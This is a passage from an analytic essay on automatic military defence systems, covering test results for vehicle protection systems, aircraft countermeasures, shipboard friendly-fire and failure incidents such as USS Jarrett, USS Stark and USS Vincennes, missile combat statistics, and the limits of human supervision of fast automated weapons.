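Early American tests did not support the industry's claims. In its 2008 defence legislation, Congress ordered live-fire trials of several systems, and the Army later concluded that none was ready for service. Kempinski and Murphy noted that the conditions were simple, since 76 per cent of the planned shots involved a single rocket-propelled grenade and none involved enemy countermeasures. Over a third of the planned shots never took place.

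Trophy did better in later tests. Breaking Defense reported that American testers had fired at a Trophy-equipped tank 48 times "without a kill". The tank's armour may have stopped some of the shots, so Trophy did not necessarily make 48 interceptions. DOT&E reported that Trophy countered most of the threats in the first round of tests, which ended in 2017.

The second round included 62 live-fire tests, some with rain, concrete walls or background clutter. Another 39 followed in 2022 on a newer version of the tank, some with gunfire, nearby vehicles or a turning turret. Trophy again stopped most threats. DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)*, its summary for 2023, notes exceptions for "certain range conditions and engagement profiles". The details are classified, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

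Iron Fist had more trouble. In 2018 it intercepted threats inconsistently, largely because some interceptors failed to explode and the launcher lost power. A redesigned version performed better in 2022 but still had deficiencies. The contractor also changed the software and calibration so often during testing that DOT&E could not assess a version representative of what the Army would buy. The Bradley has lighter armour than the Abrams, so it needs cleaner interceptions to keep the remains of a warhead from penetrating its hull.

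The Army has since committed more money to Iron Fist. DefenseMirror's *U.S. Army Awards Elbit Systems $228M Bradley Vehicle Protection Contract* reports that the $228 million order followed a September 2025 US government announcement that General Dynamics had won the Bradley programme. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for the Bradley or its active protection system, so it does not show whether the Army has fixed the problems found in 2022.

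Barton's *Elbit sells Iron Fist systems for European NATO CV90s* reports that in a company demonstration in September 2025, Elbit's Iron Fist intercepted more than a dozen solid tank rounds, which earlier systems could not stop. This suggests the technology has advanced, but a manufacturer's own demonstration is weaker evidence than an independent test under combat-like conditions.

### Guns and jammers against drones

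Many drones fly slowly enough for a person to approve each shot, but they are hard to hit. A machine-gun bullet takes about half a second to travel 400 metres, and a drone flying at 30 metres a second moves roughly 15 metres in that time. Some newer gun mounts therefore use machine vision. Software trained on images finds the drone in a camera picture, and the computer tracks it and works out where to aim.

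The manufacturers of two such mounts describe different arrangements for approving fire. The SMASH Hopper, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, is a remotely operated mount that can be fitted to vehicles. An operator selects the target and authorises the shot, and the computer then waits to fire until the bullet is likely to hit. This is semi-autonomous under the US definitions. Allen Control Systems, the American maker of the Bullfrog turret, said in 2024 that an operator approved firing, but that the turret could work without approval if the US government wanted. Both companies are describing how their mounts are meant to work, so their statements are not evidence of how often the software mistakes a bird for a drone.

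Approval is useful here because an operator can look at what is behind the drone. A rifle-calibre bullet that misses can travel more than 3 kilometres, so a correctly identified drone may still be a bad target if a village is behind it.

Active protection systems can also engage drones, without approval for each shot. TWZ's *Iron Fist Active Protection System For Armor Can Shoot Down Drones* (2026) describes a video of Iron Fist doing so. A vehicle could in principle have both automatic interceptors for drones that get close and, for those farther away, a gun that needs approval to fire.

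Armies are also adding soft-kill defences. BAE Systems (2026) announced that it had won a US Army programme to equip vehicles with electronic countermeasures that confuse or jam the guidance of missiles and drones. The company argues that this saves interceptors, of which a vehicle carries only a few. Its announcement does not specify whether the crew must approve each use.

Soft kill has to suit the threat. Kempinski and Murphy point out that a radar jammer does not work against an infrared tracker. An unguided rocket-propelled grenade cannot be jammed, so a vehicle still needs hard kill to stop it. Kempinski and Murphy also note that some American jammers in Iraq and Afghanistan disrupted the Army's own radios.

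### How aircraft detect a missile

Military aircraft use several kinds of missile-warning sensor. Ultraviolet sensors detect a missile motor's hot exhaust at wavelengths that the ozone layer filters out of sunlight, so the exhaust stands out against a dark background. Infrared sensors detect heat, but fires and reflected sunlight can interfere with them. A small radar can measure a missile's distance and speed directly, but an enemy may detect its signals. Aircraft also carry receivers that warn the crew when a hostile radar is tracking them.

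An ultraviolet or infrared sensor measures direction and brightness but not distance. If a bright spot stays in the same direction and grows brighter, it may be on a collision course. In a simple case, its brightness also gives a rough estimate of the time left. Brightness *I* falls with the square of distance *R*, so for a missile approaching at a steady speed *v*, brightness rises at a rate *r* = 2*Iv*/*R*. Since the time to impact is *R*/*v*, this gives:

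*t* = 2*I* / *r*

If the brightness is rising by 50 per cent of its current value each second, about four seconds remain. The estimate is rough, because the motor's output changes and the air absorbs some of the light.

### Flares, chaff and lasers

After the system identifies a missile, it selects a countermeasure. Flares burn hot to draw away heat-seeking missiles. Chaff is a cloud of thin metal-coated fibres that reflect radar. The ALE-47, a dispenser on many American aircraft, has a semi-automatic mode in which the computer selects a response and a crew member triggers it. It also has an automatic mode that needs no approval.

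Some aircraft also carry a small turret that points a laser at the missile's heat-seeking sensor. The laser pulses dazzle the sensor or feed it false signals, so the missile steers away. On large American aircraft, a system called LAIRCM does this automatically and alerts the crew to the attack.

Aircraft rely mostly on soft kill because most of the missiles fired at them have guidance that can be misled. Few helicopters could also spare the 2.3 tonnes that Trophy adds to a tank. Intercepting a missile at close range is also more dangerous for an aircraft than for a tank. DOT&E expects the Abrams's armour to absorb the debris after Trophy hits a warhead, but an aircraft has a thin skin, and many anti-aircraft warheads are designed to explode nearby and spray fragments, so an interceptor would have to stop the missile much farther away.

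### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm usually does an aircraft little harm. If the laser responds to a fire on the ground, it is briefly unavailable for a real missile. An unnecessary flare uses up part of a limited stock and may reveal the aircraft's position. Firing an interceptor or a gun unnecessarily, by contrast, could kill someone.

A simple calculation shows how this affects the decision to respond. Let *B* be the loss that a response would prevent if the missile is real, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile on average if the probability of a real missile is higher than:

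*p* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that *B* is 1,000 in arbitrary units. If wasting a flare is a loss of 1, the system should respond when the probability of a real attack is above about 0.1 per cent. If mistakenly launching an interceptor is a loss of 100, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. Designers can therefore make a flare dispenser much more sensitive than a gun. But wasting a flare becomes a greater loss as the stock runs down, because the last few may be needed for a real attack.

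Soft-kill defences can still do harm. In 2007 a flare from an American F-16 on a training flight started a fire in New Jersey that burned about 70 square kilometres.

The Department of Defense directive does not require senior review for autonomous weapon systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. Unlike the exemption for defending crewed platforms, this one does not require operator supervision or a time-critical or saturation attack. A laser that only jams a missile's sensor fits this exemption well. An aircraft that fired interceptors automatically would need to qualify under the crewed-platform exemption or go through senior review.

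### Hard kill for aircraft

Dedicated hard-kill defences for aircraft still appear to be experimental. The US Air Force worked for years on SHiELD, a laser pod intended to let fighters shoot down incoming missiles, but ended the programme in 2024 without testing the complete weapon on a fighter in flight. Its research laboratory has also funded the Miniature Self-Defense Munition, a small missile meant to intercept other missiles.

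Artis has claimed that Iron Curtain could protect helicopters too, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Stryker tests give reason to doubt this, because interceptions that regularly damaged an armoured vehicle would probably do much more harm to a helicopter, unless Artis could make them happen farther away.

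## What has happened when shipboard defences fired wrongly or did not fire?

An automatic defence can fail by firing at something that is not a threat or by not firing at a real one. Crews often reduce one of these dangers in a way that increases the other. A gun in automatic mode can fire at a missile that nobody aboard has noticed, but it may also fire at a friendly aircraft, whereas a gun in standby will not fire at either.

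Six incidents between 1987 and 2024 each involved the defences of a single ship. Other well-known disasters raise different questions. The crew of USS Vincennes themselves decided to fire at an Iranian airliner in 1988. Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024 shot down friendly aircraft while operating within larger forces. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the Gettysburg's mistake partly to a lack of cohesion across its carrier strike group.

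### Firing at the wrong thing

In October 1989 the cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the US East Coast. According to the usual account, the gun hit the drone, then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, an amphibious assault ship nearby, killing an officer and wounding another sailor.

The gun may well have worked as its designers intended. A falling drone can still meet the Phalanx's limits on speed and path, and those limits don't account for a friendly ship behind the target. People have to prevent such hits by keeping other ships out of the line of fire or by blocking the gun from firing toward them. The usual account includes neither the gun's mode nor an official finding, so it is unclear whether the main error was in the exercise plan, the settings or the software.

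The case of USS Jarrett is better documented. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate was near the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait, with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The Missouri launched chaff to decoy missiles, and the Jarrett's gun fired a short burst at the chaff. The ships were two to three miles apart, more than twice the gun's effective range, but the battleship's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the Missouri. Three bounced off and one went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

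The Pentagon has published two versions of this account on GulfLINK, a website about the war. *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* says the gun "malfunctioned", while the other version, *TAB H*, calls the burst an "anomaly". A malfunction implies that something broke, but an anomaly could also be a working gun in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Neither version gives a cause. A chaff cloud drifts with the wind and should normally be too slow for the Phalanx to engage, which suggests either a fault or a minimum target speed that was set too low.

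The sources also disagree about when the gun fired. In both Pentagon versions, the Missouri launched its chaff while the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was shooting down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst in a later false alarm, after the Gloucester had left. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned that a missile was probably on its way. If this is right, there was no missile, and a human mistake led to the chaff that set off the gun.

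In June 1996 an American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise in the Pacific, and the ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both aviators ejected and the destroyer's crew rescued them. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face, according to The Spokesman-Review.

After a Japanese ship accidentally shot down a U.S. Navy plane, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) quoted a Japanese navy official who thought a mechanical problem might be to blame. Officials stopped the ships from using live ammunition until they knew more. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) later reported that investigators had instead blamed the gunnery officer, who ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. They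 also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake.

The finding of human error is convincing, but the equipment could not compensate for the error. An aircraft and the target it tows fly the same course at about the same speed, with the aircraft in front, so the Phalanx's checks on speed and path cannot distinguish them. The aviators' safety therefore depended on an officer waiting for a radio call. Of the three wrong firings, only the Jarrett's has been officially attributed to the machine.

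### Not firing at a real threat

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. The captain maintained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that his defences had been fully operational. He said his first warning came from a lookout who saw a missile with only a few seconds left.

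This did not explain why a gun designed to react within seconds had not fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reported that officials were puzzled by the lack of radar warning, because the jet had fired from about 12 miles away. An Exocet flies at just over 300 metres a second, so it would have taken about a minute to reach the ship.

According to later accounts of the Navy's formal investigation, the crew had left the Phalanx in standby and had not readied the decoy launchers in time. The gun could therefore have been working, as the captain said, and still not have fired. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship either, because on frigates of this class the Phalanx sits near the stern, where the superstructure blocks its view forward.

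In *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, Schulte (1994) blamed inattentiveness and complacency for the failure to counter the missiles. But a crew that expects no attack also has a sensible reason to avoid automatic fire, because most nearby aircraft are harmless.

The Israeli corvette INS Hanit faced a similar choice during the 2006 Lebanon war. On 14 July Hezbollah hit it with an anti-ship missile off Beirut, killing four sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, Barak interceptor missiles, jammers and decoys. According to Israeli press reports on the navy's inquiry, an officer had switched off the missile defences without telling the captain. The crew did not know that Hezbollah had such a missile, and Israeli aircraft were flying nearby, so automatic fire looked like the greater danger. These details are less certain than those of the Danish case below because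 they come from press reports rather than a published inquiry.

On 9 March 2024, the crew of the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt shot down four drones over the southern Red Sea in just under an hour. They were alert and had their weapons ready, but two of the weapons failed. According to *Redegørelse (uklassificeret udgave)* (2024), the public account by the Danish Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen), the crew tried and failed to fire an Evolved SeaSparrow air-defence missile at the fourth drone, and the missiles stayed unavailable for about 30 minutes. The ship's 35 mm gun also stopped working in the second half of the engagement and did not recover until the last drone was down.

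The missile failure began in one of the ship's two launcher systems after it fired the first missile. Two launches later, the fault also affected the other system. Investigators had no record of such a fault before. The crew later accidentally triggered a separate error in the command-and-control system, but the missiles were already out of action, so this error probably did not affect them.

During the fight, the crew misidentified the problem. The Danish defence procurement agency already knew of a software weakness that could lock the system if operators used it in a certain way. In training the previous year, the crew had trouble at least twice passing data between the command-and-control system and one of the fire-control radars. They blamed the simulated environment, concluded that the fault could not happen in real combat, and changed how operators used the equipment.

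Because of the misdiagnosis, the agency told the ship four days after the engagement to stop guiding missiles with one of its radars. It lifted the restriction eight days later, when the data pointed to a launcher instead. *Denmark fires chief of defense runs into more naval issues* (Defense News, 2024) reports that Thales, the radar's manufacturer, also said the preliminary data did not indicate a radar problem.

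The crew's reports about the 76 mm gun are harder to assess. The captain estimated that about half of its shells exploded too early, but analysts could not confirm this from the ship's data. A sister ship, Niels Juel, then test-fired shells from the same batches, made in 1989 and 1992, and did not have a similar failure rate. The crew may have misjudged what they saw in the dark and confusion of the fight, or the test may not have reproduced the conditions that caused the failures.

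The captain told his superiors that the faults could have decided the battle if more threats had appeared. Maritime Danmark's *Iver Huitfeldt affyrede både missiler og kanoner* later reported that he insisted the ship had never been defenceless. These statements can both be true, since the Defence Command judged the risk from drones to be limited while the ship's main weapon against them still worked, but thought a simultaneous missile attack would have been much more dangerous. When a member of parliament asked what would have happened in such an attack, Forsvarsministeriet (2024), the Danish defence ministry, pointed to the ship's other weapons and the allied force around it, but did not estimate the chance of success.

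The cause remained unsettled for months. In December 2024, the defence minister told parliament that the search for the missile fault was still under way and should end in early 2025 (Poulsen, 2024, *Status på afdækning af fejl på luftforsvarsmissilsystemet på Iver Huitfeldt*).

### What the combat statistics show

In his master's thesis, Schulte, then a US Navy lieutenant, collected every anti-ship missile attack he could document from 1967 to 1992. He sorted the targets by whether they could defend themselves and whether they did. The last column starts with the attack on the British destroyer HMS Sheffield in May 1982, which he treated as the start of the modern period.

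| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate since the Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not defend itself | 63 | 57.5 | 91% | 98% |
| Could have, but did not | 38 | 26 | 68% | 63% |
| Defended itself | 121 | 32 | 26% | 45% |

The half hit represents a near miss that sank a wooden fishing boat. Most of the defenceless targets were merchant ships, especially tankers in the Iran-Iraq War. The middle group includes the Stark and other ships that failed to respond because of surprise, inattention or broken equipment.

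Missiles hit 68 per cent of the time when ships could have defended themselves but did not, and 26 per cent of the time when they did. Much of this difference comes from one war, so it may overstate the benefit of self-defence. In October 1973 Egyptian and Syrian boats fired 47 Soviet-made Styx missiles at Israeli vessels, and none hit. Without them, the hit rate against ships that defended themselves rises to 43 per cent (32 of 74). The Israeli crews used chaff, jamming and fast manoeuvres, which explain at least some of the misses. But Schulte also notes that the Styx was not designed to attack small, agile boats, so some of the missiles might have missed anyway.

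Comparing attacks by a single type of missile removes some of these differences. Exocets hit 52 of 53 defenceless targets. They hit ships that did not respond five times out of seven, and ships that did respond once out of four. Ships that responded were still hit least often, but the last two groups are tiny, and Schulte counted two Exocets in both. In the Falklands War, HMS Ambuscade lured these two missiles away with chaff, and they then hit the Atlantic Conveyor. He recorded two misses against a ship that defended itself and two hits against a ship that did not, although his own text describes people on the Atlantic Conveyor firing at the missiles with small arms and machine guns.

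Schulte saw the rise in the hit rate to 45 per cent since 1982 as a trend in favour of the missile. That figure comes from nine hits by 20 missiles, and five of the nine were by American missiles that struck one Iranian patrol boat, the Joshan, in 1988. Without those five shots the rate is 27 per cent, almost the same as for the whole period. There are therefore too few data to show that missiles were getting past defences more often.

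A more basic problem is that alert ships differ from surprised ones in other ways besides whether they use their weapons. Their crews expect an attack, so they are more likely to be manoeuvring, watching the right direction and sailing with escorts. Some missiles are also easier to detect, which gives crews time to respond. If those missiles are also easier to defeat, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of responding. Schulte himself also noted that an attacker can approach a defenceless ship and fire from the ideal distance, but must be more careful with a warship that might shoot back.

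Missiles fired in the same battle are not independent trials either. Egyptian boats fired 16 Styx missiles in one night battle off Baltim. If the same jamming and chaff defeated all of them, the result is closer to one success than to 16.

The thesis offers almost no evidence about automatic guns. Nearly all the successful defences relied on soft kill. Schulte found only one confirmed case of a ship shooting down an anti-ship missile, in 1991, when the Gloucester used a guided missile rather than a gun. He thought hard kill had a poor record partly because most of the systems were fired manually. That could support automation, but he had no group of ships with automatic guns to compare.

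The age of the data is another limit. The Center for Maritime Strategy, an American think tank, describes the weapons in the thesis as largely designs from the 1950s to the 1970s. USS Gravely successfully used its Phalanx, a close-in gun, in 2024, but a single interception does not give a success rate. The thesis was nonetheless one of the most significant historical sources for the naval theorist Wayne Hughes's work on missile combat, according to the Center, even though the Navy restricted access to it until 2009.

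### The missing denominator

Whether three wrong firings is a low number for such a widely used gun depends on how many hours the guns spent in automatic mode. Navies do not routinely publish those hours, so the accident rate is hard to calculate.

The estimated rate of wrong firings depends heavily on how long the guns spend in automatic mode. Suppose that 500 guns were in service for 20 years and that one wrong firing, like the Jarrett's, occurred in that mode. If each gun spent 10 hours a year in automatic mode, the total would be 100,000 hours. At 1,000 hours a year, the total would be 10 million and the rate one hundred times lower.

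A long period without accidents helps only if it is long enough. If wrong firings occur at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is:

*P* = e^(−*rT*)

If wrong firings occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. A navy would therefore need about 300,000 hours without a wrong firing to show with 95 per cent confidence that a gun fires wrongly less than once in 100,000 hours.

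Hours are also an imperfect measure, because an automatic gun on an empty sea has nothing to hit by mistake. For wrongful firings, a more useful denominator would be the number of times a friendly aircraft, a harmless boat or a chaff cloud came within the gun's reach while it was in automatic mode. For failures to fire, it would be the number of real attacks, including those the crew defeated without trouble.

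Studying near misses as well as accidents would provide much more evidence. If a gun starts to track a friendly helicopter and a sailor stops it in time, the incident shows both a weakness in the automatic system and a success for human supervision. Such cases rarely become public, so the known record may understate both the danger of the guns and the usefulness of the sailors who supervise them.

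Even serious failures can take time to become public. Four days after the Iver Huitfeldt's engagement, Denmark's chief of defence briefed party leaders and members of two parliamentary committees on the four drones but did not mention the problems with the weapons. The detailed technical report remains secret.

Some of the evidence about the Gloucester's interception, the only confirmed hard kill in Schulte's data, is also secret. He cites a secret study of that attack and concludes that the Silkworm could easily have hit the Missouri. The missile was hard to stop because of blind zones in the ships' weapons, failures to detect it, nearby minefields and difficulty in telling friend from foe.

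## Can the crew supervise a system that acts in seconds?

The US definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires a design that gives operators "the ability to intervene" before unacceptable damage occurs, but it does not specify how often a real crew would have to succeed. The Department of Defense directive does not aim to eliminate mistakes either, as its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. In practice, a crew's ability to intervene depends on how much time the equipment leaves them and whether they notice that something is wrong.

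### How much of the 31 seconds is left

In the earlier example, the faster missile takes 31 seconds to reach the ship from the radar horizon, and the defence uses part of that time. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) lists response times of about six seconds for several close-in systems, including the Goalkeeper, and about eight seconds for the Tor-M1, a Russian missile system. These times are for automatic mode, so they include no time for a person to look at the track.

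An interceptor also takes time to reach its target. Suppose it averages 900 metres a second and the captain wants it to meet the threat at least 5 km from the ship. Against the faster missile, the interceptor must launch while the threat is still 10 km away.

| | Faster missile (900 m/s) | Slower missile (300 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| From radar horizon to impact | 31 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Latest launch after detection | 20 seconds | 70 seconds |
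| Left for the crew after six seconds of machine time | 14 seconds | 64 seconds |

Pressing a button takes a fraction of a second, so the crew would spend nearly all of the 14 seconds noticing the track and deciding what it is. Few public measurements of that step exist. In the Aegis demonstration that Scharre watched, the crew took less than 30 seconds to launch in Semi-Auto, which may or may not be fast enough for a 20-second deadline. The crew was also expecting a threat and faced only one.

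A supervisor in automatic mode has even less time, because the computer launches without the crew's approval. If it launches six seconds after detection, the crew have less than six seconds to prevent the launch. If the interceptor can be aborted, they can still stop it during its flight of about 12 seconds.

The supervision described in the definition is therefore realistic against a single slower missile, and for stopping a gun that keeps firing at the wrong thing. It offers much less protection if the first shot does the unacceptable damage, for example by hitting a friendly aircraft.

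The directive also relies on crews exercising control beforehand by choosing the mode, sectors and engagement rules. Systems must complete engagements within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or ask the operator for further input. These limits work even if nobody reacts in time, but only if someone foresaw the situation.

### Vigilance and trust in Patriot crews

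Some of the most detailed public evidence on supervision comes from the Patriot, a land-based US Army missile system. Like Aegis, it can fire only with approval or fire unless someone stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and other air defences, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the Army.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to misidentify an aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested that the Patriot's software was too "brittle" for this, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

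That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. In Hawley's account, the Army became complacent after this apparent success and reduced its crews' training and experience.

After Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers this unrealistic to expect of anyone. Automation gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. When something unusual happens, they must work out what the system has been doing before they can judge whether to intervene.

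A crew that has seen the computer perform well for a long time may accept its output too readily and stop making sensible checks, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. But Hawley also warns against too little trust, because operators who insist on controlling every step may be overwhelmed in a saturation attack. He wants crews to learn from experience when they can rely on the system and when they need to check it more closely.

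Supervising such a system takes more training than the Army provided. Before 2003, crews mostly practised fixed drills that qualified them for duty but did little to prepare them for ambiguous cases. Hawley concludes that a supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained. The Army later added exercises based on the 2003 incidents and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

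Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper. He recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that it had "predicted everything that happened" in 2003. This makes his explanation more credible, although he reports the remark himself and the 1992 version was unpublished. He also acknowledges that researchers in his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than how many or when. He therefore gives good reasons to expect supervision to fail, but doesn't estimate how often it does.

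Ships' crews may do better than Patriot crews. Hawley lists nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks among the organisations that stay reliable in complex and unpredictable conditions, but says Patriot units do not belong on that list. A warship's combat information centre also has more people who can notice a mistake if they check the data independently.

### What experiments can add

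A controlled experiment can measure automation bias more directly than an accident investigation can. Typically, some volunteers do a task with a computer aid that is usually right, while others do it unaided. The experimenter counts how often the aided group misses something the aid failed to flag, or follows its advice when other information contradicts it. Comparing the two groups' errors shows the effect of the aid.

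Applying the results to combat is harder, because volunteers at a desk know that a mistake will not kill anyone. Experimenters also have to make the aid fail fairly often to collect enough errors, whereas a crew may serve for years without seeing their weapon select the wrong target.

The rarity of errors also affects how useful a veto is. Suppose that a supervisor stops 90 per cent of wrong engagements but also mistakenly stops 2 per cent of correct ones:

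| Share of the computer's decisions that are wrong | Wrong engagements stopped per 1,000 decisions | Correct engagements stopped per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 | About 20 |
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 19 |

In the first case, the supervisor might let 20 missiles through for each mistake they prevent. In the second, the veto prevents more than twice as many errors as it causes. A captain therefore has more reason to require approval in crowded airspace, where the computer is more likely to be wrong, than on an empty sea under missile attack.

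### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system was tracking the airliner correctly. The captain decided to fire because his crew had given him wrong information.

The Iran-Iraq War had spread to shipping in the Persian Gulf. After the attack on USS Stark in 1987, the US Navy had told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. That morning the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and had entered Iranian waters, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office. The airliner took off for Dubai 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the fight.

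The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data recordings to reconstruct what followed. An operator saw an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The operator's equipment did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield. Aegis had recorded only the airliner's own code, of a type that civilian aircraft use.

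The mistake went uncorrected despite several chances to catch it. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. The ship broadcast ten warnings on distress frequencies, but none on those used by air traffic control, and the airliner did not reply.

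Shortly before the captain's decision, a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the report without checking the altitude on the console in front of him.

| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude around the time of firing | 7,800 feet (2,400 m), descending | 12,950 feet (3,950 m), climbing |
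| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| IFF | A military code linked to F-14s | Only a code of a type used by civilian aircraft |

The first public statements repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

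The crew had much more time than a fast missile would have allowed. They decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after detecting the airliner. The captain had known about it for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds, about seven times as long as the 31 seconds in the missile example. But he was also directing the gun battle. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to use the other had sent loose objects flying. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide.

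The false reports of a descent have two main explanations. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. Cox points instead to a confusing change of track numbers. The computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its original one, 4474, to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, he received accurate information about the jet.

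The recorded data give Cox's explanation some support. About two minutes before the ship fired, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. But a mix-up of track numbers does not explain why nobody noticed the correct altitude on the consoles, so both explanations may be partly right.

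Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report might have been "pivotal". The investigating officer concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data.

The displays made checking harder because the large screens the captain and his main advisers used could not show altitude in real time. They had to look at a smaller readout or rely on others. Crowe recommended showing vital information on the large screens and studying how to display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The crew had trained with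 Aegis for a full year, including in simulated combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, so a lack of basic training does not explain the failure.

The crew of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, judged the same aircraft harmless. Cox reports that their captain did not share this assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. His trust in the more advanced ship removed a possible check on the Vincennes's decision. But the two crews faced different decisions, because the airliner was not flying directly towards the Sides and the Sides was not in the gun battle.

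Because a person decided to fire, the Vincennes shootdown is weak evidence that automatic fire is dangerous. It is stronger evidence that human approval offers little protection when the person relies on unchecked reports. Simple software rules might have spared the airliner. Under the invented rules described earlier, the system would not have fired, because the aircraft was inside a civilian air lane and was too slow and too high to match the rule for missiles.

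A captain who forbade all fire in the air corridors would have protected airliners but left the ship seriously exposed to attack. Crowe noted that the corridors covered more than half of the Gulf and that an attacker might use one to confuse its target.

### Is human control only nominal?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international politics and autonomous weapons, argue that human control over air defences has become "meaningless" in some situations. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined failures, including the Vincennes and Patriot incidents. They also studied the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

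Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the computer's choice instead of simply trusting it. Bode and Watts think speed and complexity often make this impossible. When a system formally requires approval but the operator has only seconds to respond, the approval becomes little more than a brief chance to object.

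Bode and Watts also argue that the problem has grown gradually, as each upgrade gave the computer a little more to do and armed forces came to accept the operator's smaller role as normal without openly debating it. They fear that this practice will weaken attempts to write meaningful human control into international law.

They show that supervision can fail more convincingly than they show how often it does. They chose cases that ended in disaster, so the study cannot show how often operators prevented one. Their catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and they acknowledge that forces may not use every automatic function their equipment has. The six-second response times measure how fast the machine can act, but a crew may have been watching the target for much longer.

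The airliner cases are also hard to interpret. The Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 reportedly had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. He appears to have made the decision himself, though critics of automation can blame a system that put him in an impossible position. A better-informed automatic system might have held fire.

Supporters of automatic defences can reply that authority given in advance is real control. A captain who spends weeks on engagement rules, tests them and decides when to activate them can think more carefully than a sailor with six seconds to press a button. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has treated systems such as the Phalanx as less troubling. Bode and Watts report that it did so because these systems operate within tight limits in fairly controlled settings, target munitions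 and allow people to override them.

This reply is convincing when the limits fit the surroundings. On an empty sea, a rule that allows fire only at very fast, low objects reflects a clear human decision. It is less adequate if friendly jets begin flying low nearby, because the captain chose it for different conditions. Someone must then notice the change and switch the mode, which again requires vigilance.

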